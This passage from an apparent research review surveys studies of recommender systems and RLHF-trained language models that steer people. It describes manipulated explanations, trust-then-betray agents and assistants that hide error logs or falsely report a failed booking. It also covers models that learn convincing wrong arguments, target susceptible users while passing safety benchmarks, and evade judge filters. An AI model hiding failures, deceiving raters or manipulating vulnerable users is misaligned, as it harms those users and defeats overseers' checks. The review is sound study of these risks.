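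All users start with tastes near 130 degrees on the circle. Their choices are partly random, and are most predictable when their tastes are near 270 degrees, with a smaller peak in predictability near 80 degrees. The recommender gains by shifting their tastes to where their choices are more predictable, as in Russell's argument about feeds.

The simulated users' tastes change by a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. At each step, users tend to shift toward tastes that suit the content they expect to see, and they expect more of whatever dominated the last screen. A recommender can therefore shift users' tastes toward one kind of content by filling the screen with it.

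The long-horizon and myopic recommenders used the same reinforcement learning algorithm. Carroll and colleagues scored both in three ways, based on the items users chose.

| Scored by the user's | Myopic | Long-horizon |
|---|---|---|
| preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement by concentrating users' preferences in the most predictable region, at 270 degrees. That was 140 degrees from where they began, although the smaller peak was only 50 degrees away. A user whose preferences had stayed at 130 degrees would give content at 270 degrees a rating of −0.77.

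The myopic recommender also moved users in that direction, as a side effect of showing them whatever engaged them most at that moment. Judged by users' initial preferences, its score fell from 5.71 to 1.99, a loss of about two thirds. This accidental influence was weaker than the rewarded kind, but in this simulation shortening the horizon would have removed only part of the problem.

### Measuring a shift against what would have happened anyway

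People's tastes change even without a recommender, so a score based on initial preferences penalizes ordinary change along with manipulation. Carroll and colleagues therefore wanted to know how a user's preferences would develop if she could see and absorb all available content without a system choosing for her. Nobody can observe that, so they approximate it with the preferences she would develop under random recommendations, and call the result her natural preference shift.

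For each item the user chose under the recommender, the measure is how much more the item engages her than it would have if her preferences had shifted naturally. Summed over the session, the gap is 7.49 − (−1.09) = 8.58 for the long-horizon recommender and 3.70 for the myopic one. The long-horizon recommender does even worse by this standard than by initial preferences because the users' natural drift was mostly toward the 80-degree region, where a person rates content at 270 degrees at −0.98.

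A large gap is a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove harm, because the measure also counts welcome discoveries against the recommender. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback because they think it is safer to stay close to trusted changes when nobody can define a good change.

The random baseline depends on what is in the catalogue. In the simulation, content is spread evenly around the circle. But if a third of the uploads on a video site promoted conspiracy theories, about a third of random recommendations would too, and users' drift toward those theories would count as natural.

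With real users, someone must also estimate the preferences, because only the choices are visible. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories to infer preferences from what users saw and picked, using an assumed formula for how preferences lead to choices. The model correctly ranked the long-horizon recommender below a version trained with a penalty for shifting users' preferences, but it overestimated the unpenalized recommender's scores. It estimated 1.28 by initial preferences and 2.05 by natural ones, when the true values were −0.08 and −1.09. An auditor with only the estimates would have thought that users still mildly approved of what they were getting.

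That was also under good conditions, because half of the histories came from a policy that showed an even mix of content 80% of the time, which is close to the random baseline the model had to predict. A platform that has always ranked for engagement may have few such records.

### How much depends on the invented users

In all three studies, the learning systems influenced users when doing so earned more reward in the simulation, even though no reward function included influence. The systems in the two later studies did not need direct access to users' preferences to shift them. This answers the objection that ordinary learning algorithms could never find such a strategy. The studies can't show that real preferences shift in these ways, because the researchers wrote the rules of the simulations. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on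 its incentive to influence users, and that real settings may differ.

The strategy that earns a recommender the most reward depends on the rule for how content changes users' beliefs. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis that builds on Kasirzadeh and Evans's work, places political belief on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). An article less than 1 away from a user's belief pulls her toward it, and one further away pushes her in the opposite direction. A user at −0.5 therefore moves right after a neutral article at 0, and left after a right-wing article at 0.8. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's rule, the neutral article would have had no effect on her. In Sparr's simulation, a recommender can moderate people as easily as it can polarize them, so the outcome depends on which clicks the designer rewards. Sparr trained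 one system that earned reward only for clicks on far-left and far-right content, and another that earned it only for clicks near the centre.

Sparr's users can also leave if they see too much that they don't want to click. Kasirzadeh and Evans's users sit through a quarter of a session of posts they dislike, which real people might not do. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) presents a mathematical model of users who respond more deliberately. In this model, the opinion of a user who does not cut back her use can settle at a weighted average of her innate opinion and the recommended content. If she gradually reduces her use, her opinion drifts back to where it started. She can also cut back just enough to keep the drift within a limit she accepts while still enjoying the platform. This protects only users who notice the drift, which users in the other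 simulations cannot do.

### Language models in place of users

Some researchers now simulate users with language models, so they don't need a formula for how opinions change. Each simulated user typically has a persona and a memory of what it has seen, and chooses what to click or post. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) cites evidence that language models reproduce some patterns in human survey answers, and reviews several studies that use them to compare recommendation algorithms on simulated social networks. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) uses simulated users of this kind to compare traditional recommenders with newer ones built on generative models, in a loop where users' responses affect later recommendations.

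Most of this work examines how a given algorithm narrows what people see or polarizes them. It is more relevant to accidental influence than to whether a system trained on a long-term reward would try to influence people.

The simulated users' changes of mind also come from what the language model has learned about people from text, so researchers need to check them against real people. *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (2025) made a start by putting human participants into a network of language-model agents. The participants spent only ten minutes there, and the study had no untreated control group, so it can't separate the network's effect from changes that would have happened anyway.

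A simulator can instead learn from a particular user's past behaviour to predict how she will respond. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains recommendation policies in such a simulator, in ten-turn sessions. The researchers tested the simulator on users with strong tastes by changing their five-star ratings in a favourite category to one star, and the predicted engagement changed to match.

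A policy that plans ahead needs a simulator with this kind of sensitivity. But changing a user's old ratings changes the evidence about what she likes, and the test doesn't show whether seeing an item would change her tastes. If a simulator treats new evidence about a user's tastes as a change in them, a policy trained in it could learn to try to cultivate tastes in people who would never develop them.

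## Experiments that optimize advice against models of real people

Other researchers have tested steering on real people. They record how people respond to advice or rewards, fit a behaviour model to those responses, and search for advice that the model predicts will lead to the decision the researchers want. Then they try that advice on new participants. If they respond roughly as predicted, the steering works on people as well as in simulation.

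### Advice that overstates its confidence

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, used this method to find out how much confidence an adviser should display. Online participants answered two-choice questions in four tasks: identifying a painting's period, the US city in a photograph, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, and a person's income level. Participants marked each answer on a sliding scale, with positions nearer either end showing more confidence. They then saw the advice on the same scale and could move their marker. Bonuses rewarded confidence in right answers and penalized it in wrong ones, but participants did not learn during the experiment which answers were right.

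The advice was the average answer of an earlier group who had worked alone, which the researchers used in place of an AI model's prediction. It was right on 78% to 90% of questions, depending on the task, while participants without advice were right on 64% to 73%. It was also roughly calibrated, meaning that answers shown with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time.

Data from 246 people showed that they changed their answers after seeing the advice only about half the time. The behaviour model therefore has two parts, one that predicts whether a person will move the marker at all and one that predicts how far. The researchers then looked for the best way to change the displayed confidence without changing the recommended answer. In odds, their rule is

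displayed odds = e^β × (original odds)^α

With α = 1 and β = 0, the display is honest. With α = 2 and β = 0, it would exactly undo the habit of Xu and Dean's loan manager, who takes the square root of the odds he sees. Vodrahalli and colleagues chose the α and β that gave the most accurate final answers according to the behaviour model, and the best rule had a large β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 1, for example, advice with 60% confidence appears as 80%, advice with 90% confidence appears as 96%, and advice with confidence just above 50% appears as 73%.

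This can help because people often keep their own answer when advice is shown with low confidence. A participant who is 70% sure of her answer may ignore advice displayed at 60%, even if the advice is right more often than she is when the two disagree. She may switch if the screen shows 80%.

The researchers recruited 50 new US participants for each task and randomly assigned each person to honest or overstated advice. Overstated advice produced larger gains in accuracy and confidence in nearly all the tasks. They also applied the same rule, without refitting it, to people in the UK on two of the tasks. Final accuracy was higher with overstated advice, by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. Single-task figures are noisy because each condition had only about 25 people, but the gain in accuracy across the combined US and UK data was statistically significant (p ≈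 0.009).

This is good evidence that distorted advice can improve decisions, at least when the adviser is better than the person. Overstating confidence pushes people harder toward wrong advice as well as right advice, so the benefit depends on how often the advice is right. In the researchers' simulations, accuracy rose by 0.7 points when the advice was right 75% of the time and by 3.1 points when it was right 85% of the time. The experiment did not include experts, who may know things the adviser does not.

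Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their advice can mislead users and say the method is not currently suitable for practical use. They also treated each person's response as fixed, but participants who got feedback might learn to discount the overstated numbers, as the judge in Xu and Dean's model does. Noti and Chen's system improved decisions without any false numbers.

### Explanations built to produce a chosen decision

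AI advice often comes with an explanation, such as a list of scores showing how much each fact counted for or against the recommendation. Two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, calculate these scores. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) kept the AI's recommendations the same and changed only the explanations.

Li and Yin's participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic. The researchers first collected 15 decisions from each of 272 people. They trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. Its predictions were correct for 65% to 79% of decisions, depending on the task.

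To build a manipulated explanation, they chose a target decision for the case and started from random scores. They adjusted the scores in small steps to make the target decision more likely according to the behaviour model. The only constraint was that the scores still had to add up in favor of the AI's recommendation. Suppose the AI predicts that a woman earns more than $50,000, and the target is for the participant to disagree. A manipulated explanation might score her education at +0.5 and her occupation at −0.4. The total still supports the AI, but the large negative score gives the participant a reason to doubt it. (These numbers are invented.)

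The procedure never consulted the AI model, so the explanations contained no information about how the AI had reached its recommendation, even though they appeared to.

Li and Yin first used the method to make people's decisions less fair. They tried to get people to predict high incomes for men and low incomes for women, and to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. When people judged texts, they tried to get them to call Democratic-leaning texts biased and Republican-leaning ones unbiased, and to call texts toxic if they targeted white people but not if they targeted Black people. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations for the same cases, but the explanations came from LIME or SHAP or were manipulated.

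They measured fairness by comparing participants' error rates between groups. In the reoffending task, a false positive is a defendant who did not reoffend but whom the participant expected to. Manipulated explanations made participants' decisions significantly less fair in false positive rates on the income and reoffending tasks, and in false negative rates on the biased-text task. The effect on toxic texts was marginal. Three of the eight comparisons (two measures in four tasks) therefore showed a clear effect, which is weaker than the paper's claim that manipulated explanations "easily" influence people. The result is still worrying, because the recommendation stayed the same and only the list of scores beside it changed.

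Li and Yin then built explanations to lead people to a different target, the answer from a statistical method that combines people's unaided answers with the AI's recommendation. This method was generally more accurate than either alone. People's accuracy improved significantly in three of the four tasks. It did not improve for toxic texts, where people with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

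The two experiments used the same behaviour model and optimization and differed only in their target. An auditor who examined the software without knowing the target could not tell whether it was built to help people or to bias them.

### Did people notice?

At the end of the study, participants rated how useful, transparent and understandable the explanations were, how well the explanations matched their own reasoning, how satisfied they were with them, and how much they trusted the AI. Ratings did not differ significantly between manipulated and ordinary explanations, whether the manipulation was meant to help or to harm. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect the manipulation.

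The evidence for that conclusion is indirect. Li and Yin's survey asked for ratings but did not ask whether anything looked wrong. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with. Similar average ratings also don't prove that nobody was suspicious. Other research they cite finds that people struggle to make good use of ordinary explanations, so participants may have had little idea what a normal one should look like.

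But people who use such tools at work are in much the same position. A loan officer sees one version of the software and has no honest version to compare it with. So a company that monitored its tool through user surveys would probably not have learned that the explanations were fabricated, or which way they were pushing people.

### Steering choices through rewards

A system can also steer people without giving any advice, by controlling what happens after they choose. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained reinforcement learning agents to do this. Training the agents directly on people would have taken too long and required too many participants, so they fitted a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of past events, to records of people doing a task. They trained the agents against this network and then tested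 them on new participants recruited online.

In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and each choice earned either a cent or nothing. Before each choice, the agent decided which squares would pay if chosen. Its goal was to make people choose one target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% one might expect from equal available rewards.

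The agent often began by assigning several rewards in a row to the target square. Once a person was mostly choosing the target, the agent assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the person was unlikely to choose that one. If a simulated person tended to try the other square once and then return to the target, the agent gave the other square no reward on that try and assigned it one on the next turn. Each square had the promised number of rewards, but people rarely saw those on the other square.

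The tactics depended on an accurate model of the chooser. The researchers trained a second agent to steer a Q-learning algorithm, and it got the algorithm to choose the target square 73% of the time. The same agent got the network fitted to human choices to pick the target 58% of the time, and the agent trained on that network got the Q-learning algorithm to pick it 55% of the time. This supports the theoretical point that a system gains more from steering when its model fits the person it is steering.

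The behaviour model also overestimated the agent's performance. It predicted that the agent would reach 76%, but the agent reached 70% with real people. The researchers suggest that the participants may have differed from the people in the original data. They also note that the model learned from ordinary play, while the agent's tactics can push people into situations that ordinary play rarely produces. An optimizer may therefore exploit errors in the model that don't carry over to real people.

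In a second task, people had to press a key whenever a common shape appeared and hold back when a rare one did. The agent could change only the order of the shapes, and it didn't see how the person was doing. It spread the rare shapes through the task but put more of them near the end, when people were more likely to slip. People made an average of 11.7 errors over 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The difference is small, but the agent had very little control.

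### Building trust and then exploiting it

The third task, a trust game with ten rounds, is closest to human-mediated reward. In each round, a person receives 20 units and can invest some of them with a trustee. The experimenter triples the investment, and the trustee decides how much to pay back. The trustee was an agent rewarded for the money it kept, so its reward depended on how much the person chose to invest.

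Suppose the person invests 10 units, which become 30. If the agent pays back half, it gives up 15. But people in the game generally invested more after the trustee had returned a larger share. If paying back half persuades the person to invest five more units in a later round, and the agent pays back nothing in that round, it recovers the 15.

The agent learned to do roughly this. It paid back a lot in the early rounds, then sharply reduced its payments, and paid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that paid back random amounts. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an agent to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. This agent also began with high payments to build trust, but then paid back in proportion to what people invested, and the gap in earnings was smaller.

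The experiments differ in how much the researchers specified in advance, which affects whether they are evidence that a system would learn to steer people on its own. Li and Yin chose the decision they wanted in every case, so their experiment shows what someone can do deliberately with a behaviour model. In the trust game, the researchers chose the reward, and the agent itself learned to gain trust and then exploit it. It was responding to an incentive to influence people, and its strategy worked on real participants. But the game was simple, with only five possible repayments, and the reward put the agent in direct conflict with the other player. A tool rewarded for patients' recovery would have much less to gain from betraying the clinician's trust.

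### Ratings that change people's ratings

All these experiments steered what people chose. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) came closer to testing whether a system can change what people like. The researchers altered a recommender's prediction of how much people would like an item, showed them the altered prediction, and looked at how they then rated the item. They did not optimize anything.

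*Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, a 2011 workshop paper on the same research, describes the first experiment. It analyzed ratings from 206 people who watched the same sitcom episode, which none of them had seen before, and rated it on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers told most of them that the system predicted they would rate it 1.5 or 4.5, but had actually assigned the number at random. They told some people that the system was still in early development.

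People's own ratings moved toward the number they were shown. The size of the effect depended on how reliable they thought the system was, so having a number in mind did not fully explain it. In later experiments, the effect grew in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted the prediction.

A proportional effect gives a very simple behaviour model. If t is the rating a person would give without seeing a prediction, s is the prediction on the screen, and k is how strongly it pulls her, her rating is

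r = t + k(s − t)

Suppose k is 0.3 (an invented value). If her own rating would have been 3 and the system predicts 4, she gives 3.3. The measured error is then 0.7, although the prediction was off by 1. The workshop paper warns that this bias can make recommenders look more accurate than they are. But if the developers reward accuracy, the bias doesn't give the system an incentive to make false predictions. The measured error is always 0.7 times the true error, so an honest prediction still minimizes it.

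If the developers reward the system for high ratings instead, it gains by exaggerating. Predicting 5 for everything would raise this person's rating from 3 to 3.6. The gain would shrink if she came to see the predictions as unreliable.

A distorted rating can also affect what the system recommends later. If the recommender stores 3.6 as her true rating, it may recommend more shows like that one, even if she doesn't want them. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* describes this as contamination of the system's inputs, which makes future recommendations worse. The paper explores a way to correct ratings after people submit them. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, studied different ways of displaying ratings.

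It is less clear whether the prediction changed what people liked. They gave their ratings immediately after watching, and the prediction could have changed how they used the scale without changing how much they enjoyed the show. Someone who gave the episode a 4 instead of a 3 might be no more likely to watch another one next week. Adomavicius and colleagues doubt that people have fixed preferences, and think they often construct a preference when they have to state it. If that's right, the prediction did influence the preference itself. But a preference constructed on the spot may also disappear quickly, so the result is weak evidence for a shift that a recommender could exploit over months.

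### Training people to fit the algorithm's assumptions

In most of these experiments, researchers fitted a model to people and adapted the advice or the rewards to it. Researchers can also change how people respond so that they fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in randomized experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, infers a reward function from people's comparisons of a system's behaviour, so it has to assume something about how people make those comparisons.

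The most common assumption is that people prefer whichever sequence of actions earns more reward along the way. Another is that they prefer the one closer to the best possible decisions. In the game used in the experiment, a vehicle loses one point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 when it reaches its destination. Suppose one vehicle makes three moves away from the destination and collects three coins, while another makes three moves toward it and collects none. The first has earned 0 points so far and the second has lost 3. But the first is now six moves further from the destination, so it will finish three points behind if both take the shortest route from there and collect no more coins. The two assumptions therefore predict opposite preferences.

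Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first displayed the relevant quantity beside each sequence, without telling people to use it. Comparisons from both treated groups fitted the intended model significantly better than those from a control group, with 39 to 43 participants in each group. The algorithm generally learned better reward functions from the treated groups' comparisons.

Nobody could display these quantities in practice, because they depend on the reward function, which the algorithm is meant to learn. The researchers therefore also trained people to calculate the quantities and use them to compare sequences, with ten participants per group. This again made comparisons fit the intended model better. Training people to compare sequences by how far they departed from the best decisions also improved the learned reward functions, but training them to add up the points earned along the way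 led to comparatively poor ones. Training can thus make people more predictable to an algorithm while the algorithm learns less about what they want.

The researchers say they wanted to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They could be fairly confident that the preferences stayed the same, because they had taught everyone how the game was scored. Ordinary preferences, such as which of two essays is better, have no agreed scoring rule to check the answers against. If training changed what people valued in an essay, the data might look the same as if it had only taught them to express their values more clearly.

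A further experiment tested whether the training carried over to a new game with different rewards. Participants learned to compare sequences in the delivery game, then judged sequences in the new one. People trained to add up the points continued to do so. The judgments of people trained on the other method matched its assumption no better than the control group's did. The researchers suspect this was because the harder calculation had tired them out.

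This experiment comes closest, of those described here, to testing whether influence lasts beyond the setting that produced it, though it concerns a method of judging taught in the same study. Dezfouli's agents steered people while they were playing, and Li and Yin's explanations affected the decision in front of the participant. Carroll and colleagues' theorem about long horizons depends on the person staying changed. To test that directly, researchers would have to steer people's preferences, remove the system, and weeks later compare those people with others it had never advised.

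## Language models trained on human approval

Companies train chatbots much as Dezfouli and colleagues trained their agents, though the companies aim to make the chatbots helpful. They collect people's judgements of a chatbot's answers, fit a model that predicts those judgements, and train the chatbot to give answers that the model predicts people will rate highly.

### How a judgement becomes a reward

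A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, so it starts by imitating what people write. Developers then usually train it to copy example answers, a stage they call supervised fine-tuning. RLHF comes next, and its standard form has three steps:

1. Raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives higher scores to the answers raters picked.
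3. Reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly.

In the second step, developers usually assume that

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

where G is an answer's score and β measures how reliably raters pick the higher-scoring answer. With β = 1, an answer that wins 73% of its comparisons with a rival scores one point more than the rival. The formula has no term for truth, so a false answer that wins 73% of the time because it sounds confident gets the same extra point.

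Some methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model straight from the comparisons. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a thumbs up or thumbs down on single answers, which is the kind of feedback that chatbot users give. With any of these methods, the reward is human-mediated:

prompt → answer → rater's belief → rating → reward

When a language model is trained on human approval, the decision that determines the reward is the rater's rating. Raters usually rate an answer when they read it, before anyone has acted on it, so the reward reflects how well they expect the answer to work. Some proposals for safer objectives rely on this.

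The reward model in step 2 is a behaviour model, and it also supplies the reward in step 3. Usually no rater is present by then, so a causal diagram of step 3 alone has no path through anyone's beliefs. The missing path offers little protection, because if fluent but false answers persuaded the raters in step 1, the reward model scores such answers highly and step 3 produces more of them. Carey and colleagues warn that one variable can stand in for another, and here the reward model stands in for the rater.

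### Raters who see part of what happened

Some assistants now run commands and search the web, while the person rating them sees only a final reply or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF in that situation. Let G be the true value of everything the assistant did, and G_obs the value the rater expects it to have, given the part she saw. The paper proves that if the same events always look the same to her, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest average G_obs, even if another policy has a higher average G.

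The rater overestimates the assistant when G_obs is above G and underestimates it when G_obs is below G. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing one policy with another. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it makes the rater overestimate more and also looks better to her. It shows overjustification if it makes her underestimate less but is actually worse. (Unlike Sahbane and colleagues' definition of deception, neither requires any intention.)

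Their theorem compares a policy that looks best with a policy that is best, where neither policy is both. The one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. For any policy,

average G_obs − average G = average overestimation − average underestimation

The policy that looks best has the higher average G_obs and the lower average G, so its average difference G_obs − G is larger. It must therefore have a larger overestimation, a smaller underestimation, or both.

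In their example, an assistant installs two pieces of software and the rater reads the log. The first installation works and is worth 1. The second is worth 10 if it succeeds and −5 if it fails. The assistant can add a command that hides the error message, but a hidden failure is worth −6 to the rater. When a hidden attempt fails, the log shows only the first installation, as if the assistant had stopped there. Suppose the second installation works half the time, and a rater who sees such a log thinks there is a 50% chance that a failure was hidden.

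| After the first installation, the assistant | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| tries the second and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries the second and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |
| stops | 1 | −2 |

Hiding errors looks best to the rater because she values a silent log at −2 and a log with a visible failure at −4. She already suspects that a silent log may hide a failure, but training stops favouring hidden errors only when she puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6, or about 83%.

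Greater suspicion can cause overjustification. Suppose the second installation works only one time in ten, so the assistant should stop after the first, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1 but the rater estimates it at −4.4, while an openly logged attempt is worth −2.5 and the rater estimates it correctly. Training then favours attempting the second installation, even though it usually fails, because the visible failure shows that the assistant hid nothing.

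A rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaved, and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, would judge it correctly on average, though Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. They tried building the rater's limited view into the reward model. With simulated raters, this led to the best policy in three of four test cases. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors, because the comparisons did not contain enough information to determine the true reward. The method also requires developers to know what raters believe about things they can't see.

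### Approval without correctness

Raters who can see everything may still lack the time to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF in that case teaches a model to be convincing when it is wrong. The researchers did not instruct the models to mislead anyone or design a reward to encourage it.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a short program. For the first task, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model against one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare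 chatbots.

The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, people usually checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests. This crude reward agreed with human judgements nearly as well as two people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63).

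They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after RLHF, without saying which were which. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers ten minutes per program, and both earned more for correct judgements. Correctness barely changed after RLHF, but people's judgements did:

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | People's error rate | Wrong answers that people approved |
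|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing at random between two possible answers. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so it compares how people responded to different wrong answers to the same questions.

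Before RLHF, the models already invented evidence and argued for wrong answers, but their arguments often contradicted themselves or cited something irrelevant. After RLHF, the invented evidence was more convincing and the arguments more consistent. Programs became harder to read, so people relied on tests they wrote themselves, which the wrong programs tended to pass. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

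In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness. Correctness improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often, so reinforcement learning by itself did not make the answers misleading. The evaluators had played no part in training the models, so the behavior that earned reward in training also worked on new people.

The experiment is good evidence about people who can't check an answer properly. The readers were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF, and someone with an hour for each passage might not have been misled. The programming result is weaker evidence because its reward didn't use human judgement, and the rise in error rates, measured with only ten evaluators, was barely significant (p = 0.049).

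Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the RLHF model, it did little better than guessing.

### Singling out the users who can be won over

Paid raters are usually anonymous to the model, so it can only learn what works on the average rater. But a chatbot that learns from its own users' thumbs up has information about the person rating it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to study what a model does with that information.

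The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, which rated every reply from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, updated the model with KTO, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

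| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use | encourage the habit |
| Booking | asks for a ticket, and the booking tool fails out of sight | claim that the booking succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as gambling | leave out the drawbacks |
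| Politics | reveals a political opinion in a question | agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking lie is deceptive inflation, because the user can't see that the tool failed and rates the reply before discovering that there is no ticket. The advice setting is closest to the argument about human decisions, because a simulated user who took up gambling had a good experience and tended to rate the next reply more highly. The model therefore gained by influencing what she did between the two ratings.

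In these first experiments, every user gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour. That is implausible for therapy, where many people would value an honest reply, so the researchers reduced the share of these susceptible users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in them but behaved properly with everyone else.

A hypothetical example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose most users rate honest support 8 and encouragement of a bad habit 3, while susceptible users give the opposite ratings.

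| Policy | Average rating with 2% susceptible users |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 3.1 |
| Honest with everyone | 7.9 |
| Encourage only the susceptible | 8.0 |

A model that can't tell users apart does best by being honest with everyone. Once it can tell them apart, it does best by giving harmful replies to the susceptible 2% while staying honest with the other 98%. If ratings from the susceptible users rose from 3 to 8, a developer watching the average would see a gain of only 0.1. The two loan managers who needed different reports were a similar case.

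In the main version of the experiment, the model saw a short profile of each user, and the profiles of susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result held without those hints.

### Attempts to prevent it

One attempt mixed standard safety data into every round of training, but harmful behaviour fell little, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. Another used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

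In the booking setting, filtering by the judge stopped the model from claiming false success, but the model learned a subtler way to avoid bad ratings, which was to cast doubt on the user's plans, for example by mentioning the weather at the destination. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge could recognize harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce them, even though the conversations left in training were borderline ones that had passed the filter.

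Standard tests largely failed to detect the change. Even models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as the original model on benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users. When 2% of therapy users were susceptible, the trained and original models' scores did not differ. Adding safety data improved the benchmark scores without reducing the harm in the therapy setting. An auditor would therefore need to examine conversations like those in training, which outsiders usually can't obtain.

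Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful reply as good for the user, and it sometimes included plans to manipulate users for their own benefit. This looks like evidence of intention in Ward and colleagues' sense, but written reasoning does not reliably reflect how a model arrives at its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it.

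The experiments provide little evidence about long horizons because the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They call the behaviour they found "feedback gaming" because the model exploits how users already give ratings and does not need to change what users want. The model steers users, and in the booking setting deceives them, but this is not evidence of lasting changes in their preferences.

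### Rewarding changes of opinion directly

A developer can also make changing a person's mind the explicit target. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that did this with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed the issue with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

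The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, a language model then wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The language model did not change, so this is weaker optimization than reinforcement learning. With two open Llama models, the method still increased the average change of opinion by 2.32 percentage points, and it reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

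The researchers also fine-tuned the Llama models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations. This had no significant effect on persuasion (+0.26 points) and raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points. Selecting replies for their predicted effect on people, by contrast, reduced accuracy.

The loss of accuracy may be a side effect. Replies were more persuasive when they contained more factual claims, and the selected replies contained more of them. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. If false claims don't help to persuade, a penalty for them, which this training lacked, might reduce persuasiveness only slightly. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training had an average effect of 15.9 points, with 29.7% of claims inaccurate,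 compared with 9.4 points and 16.0% for the average condition.

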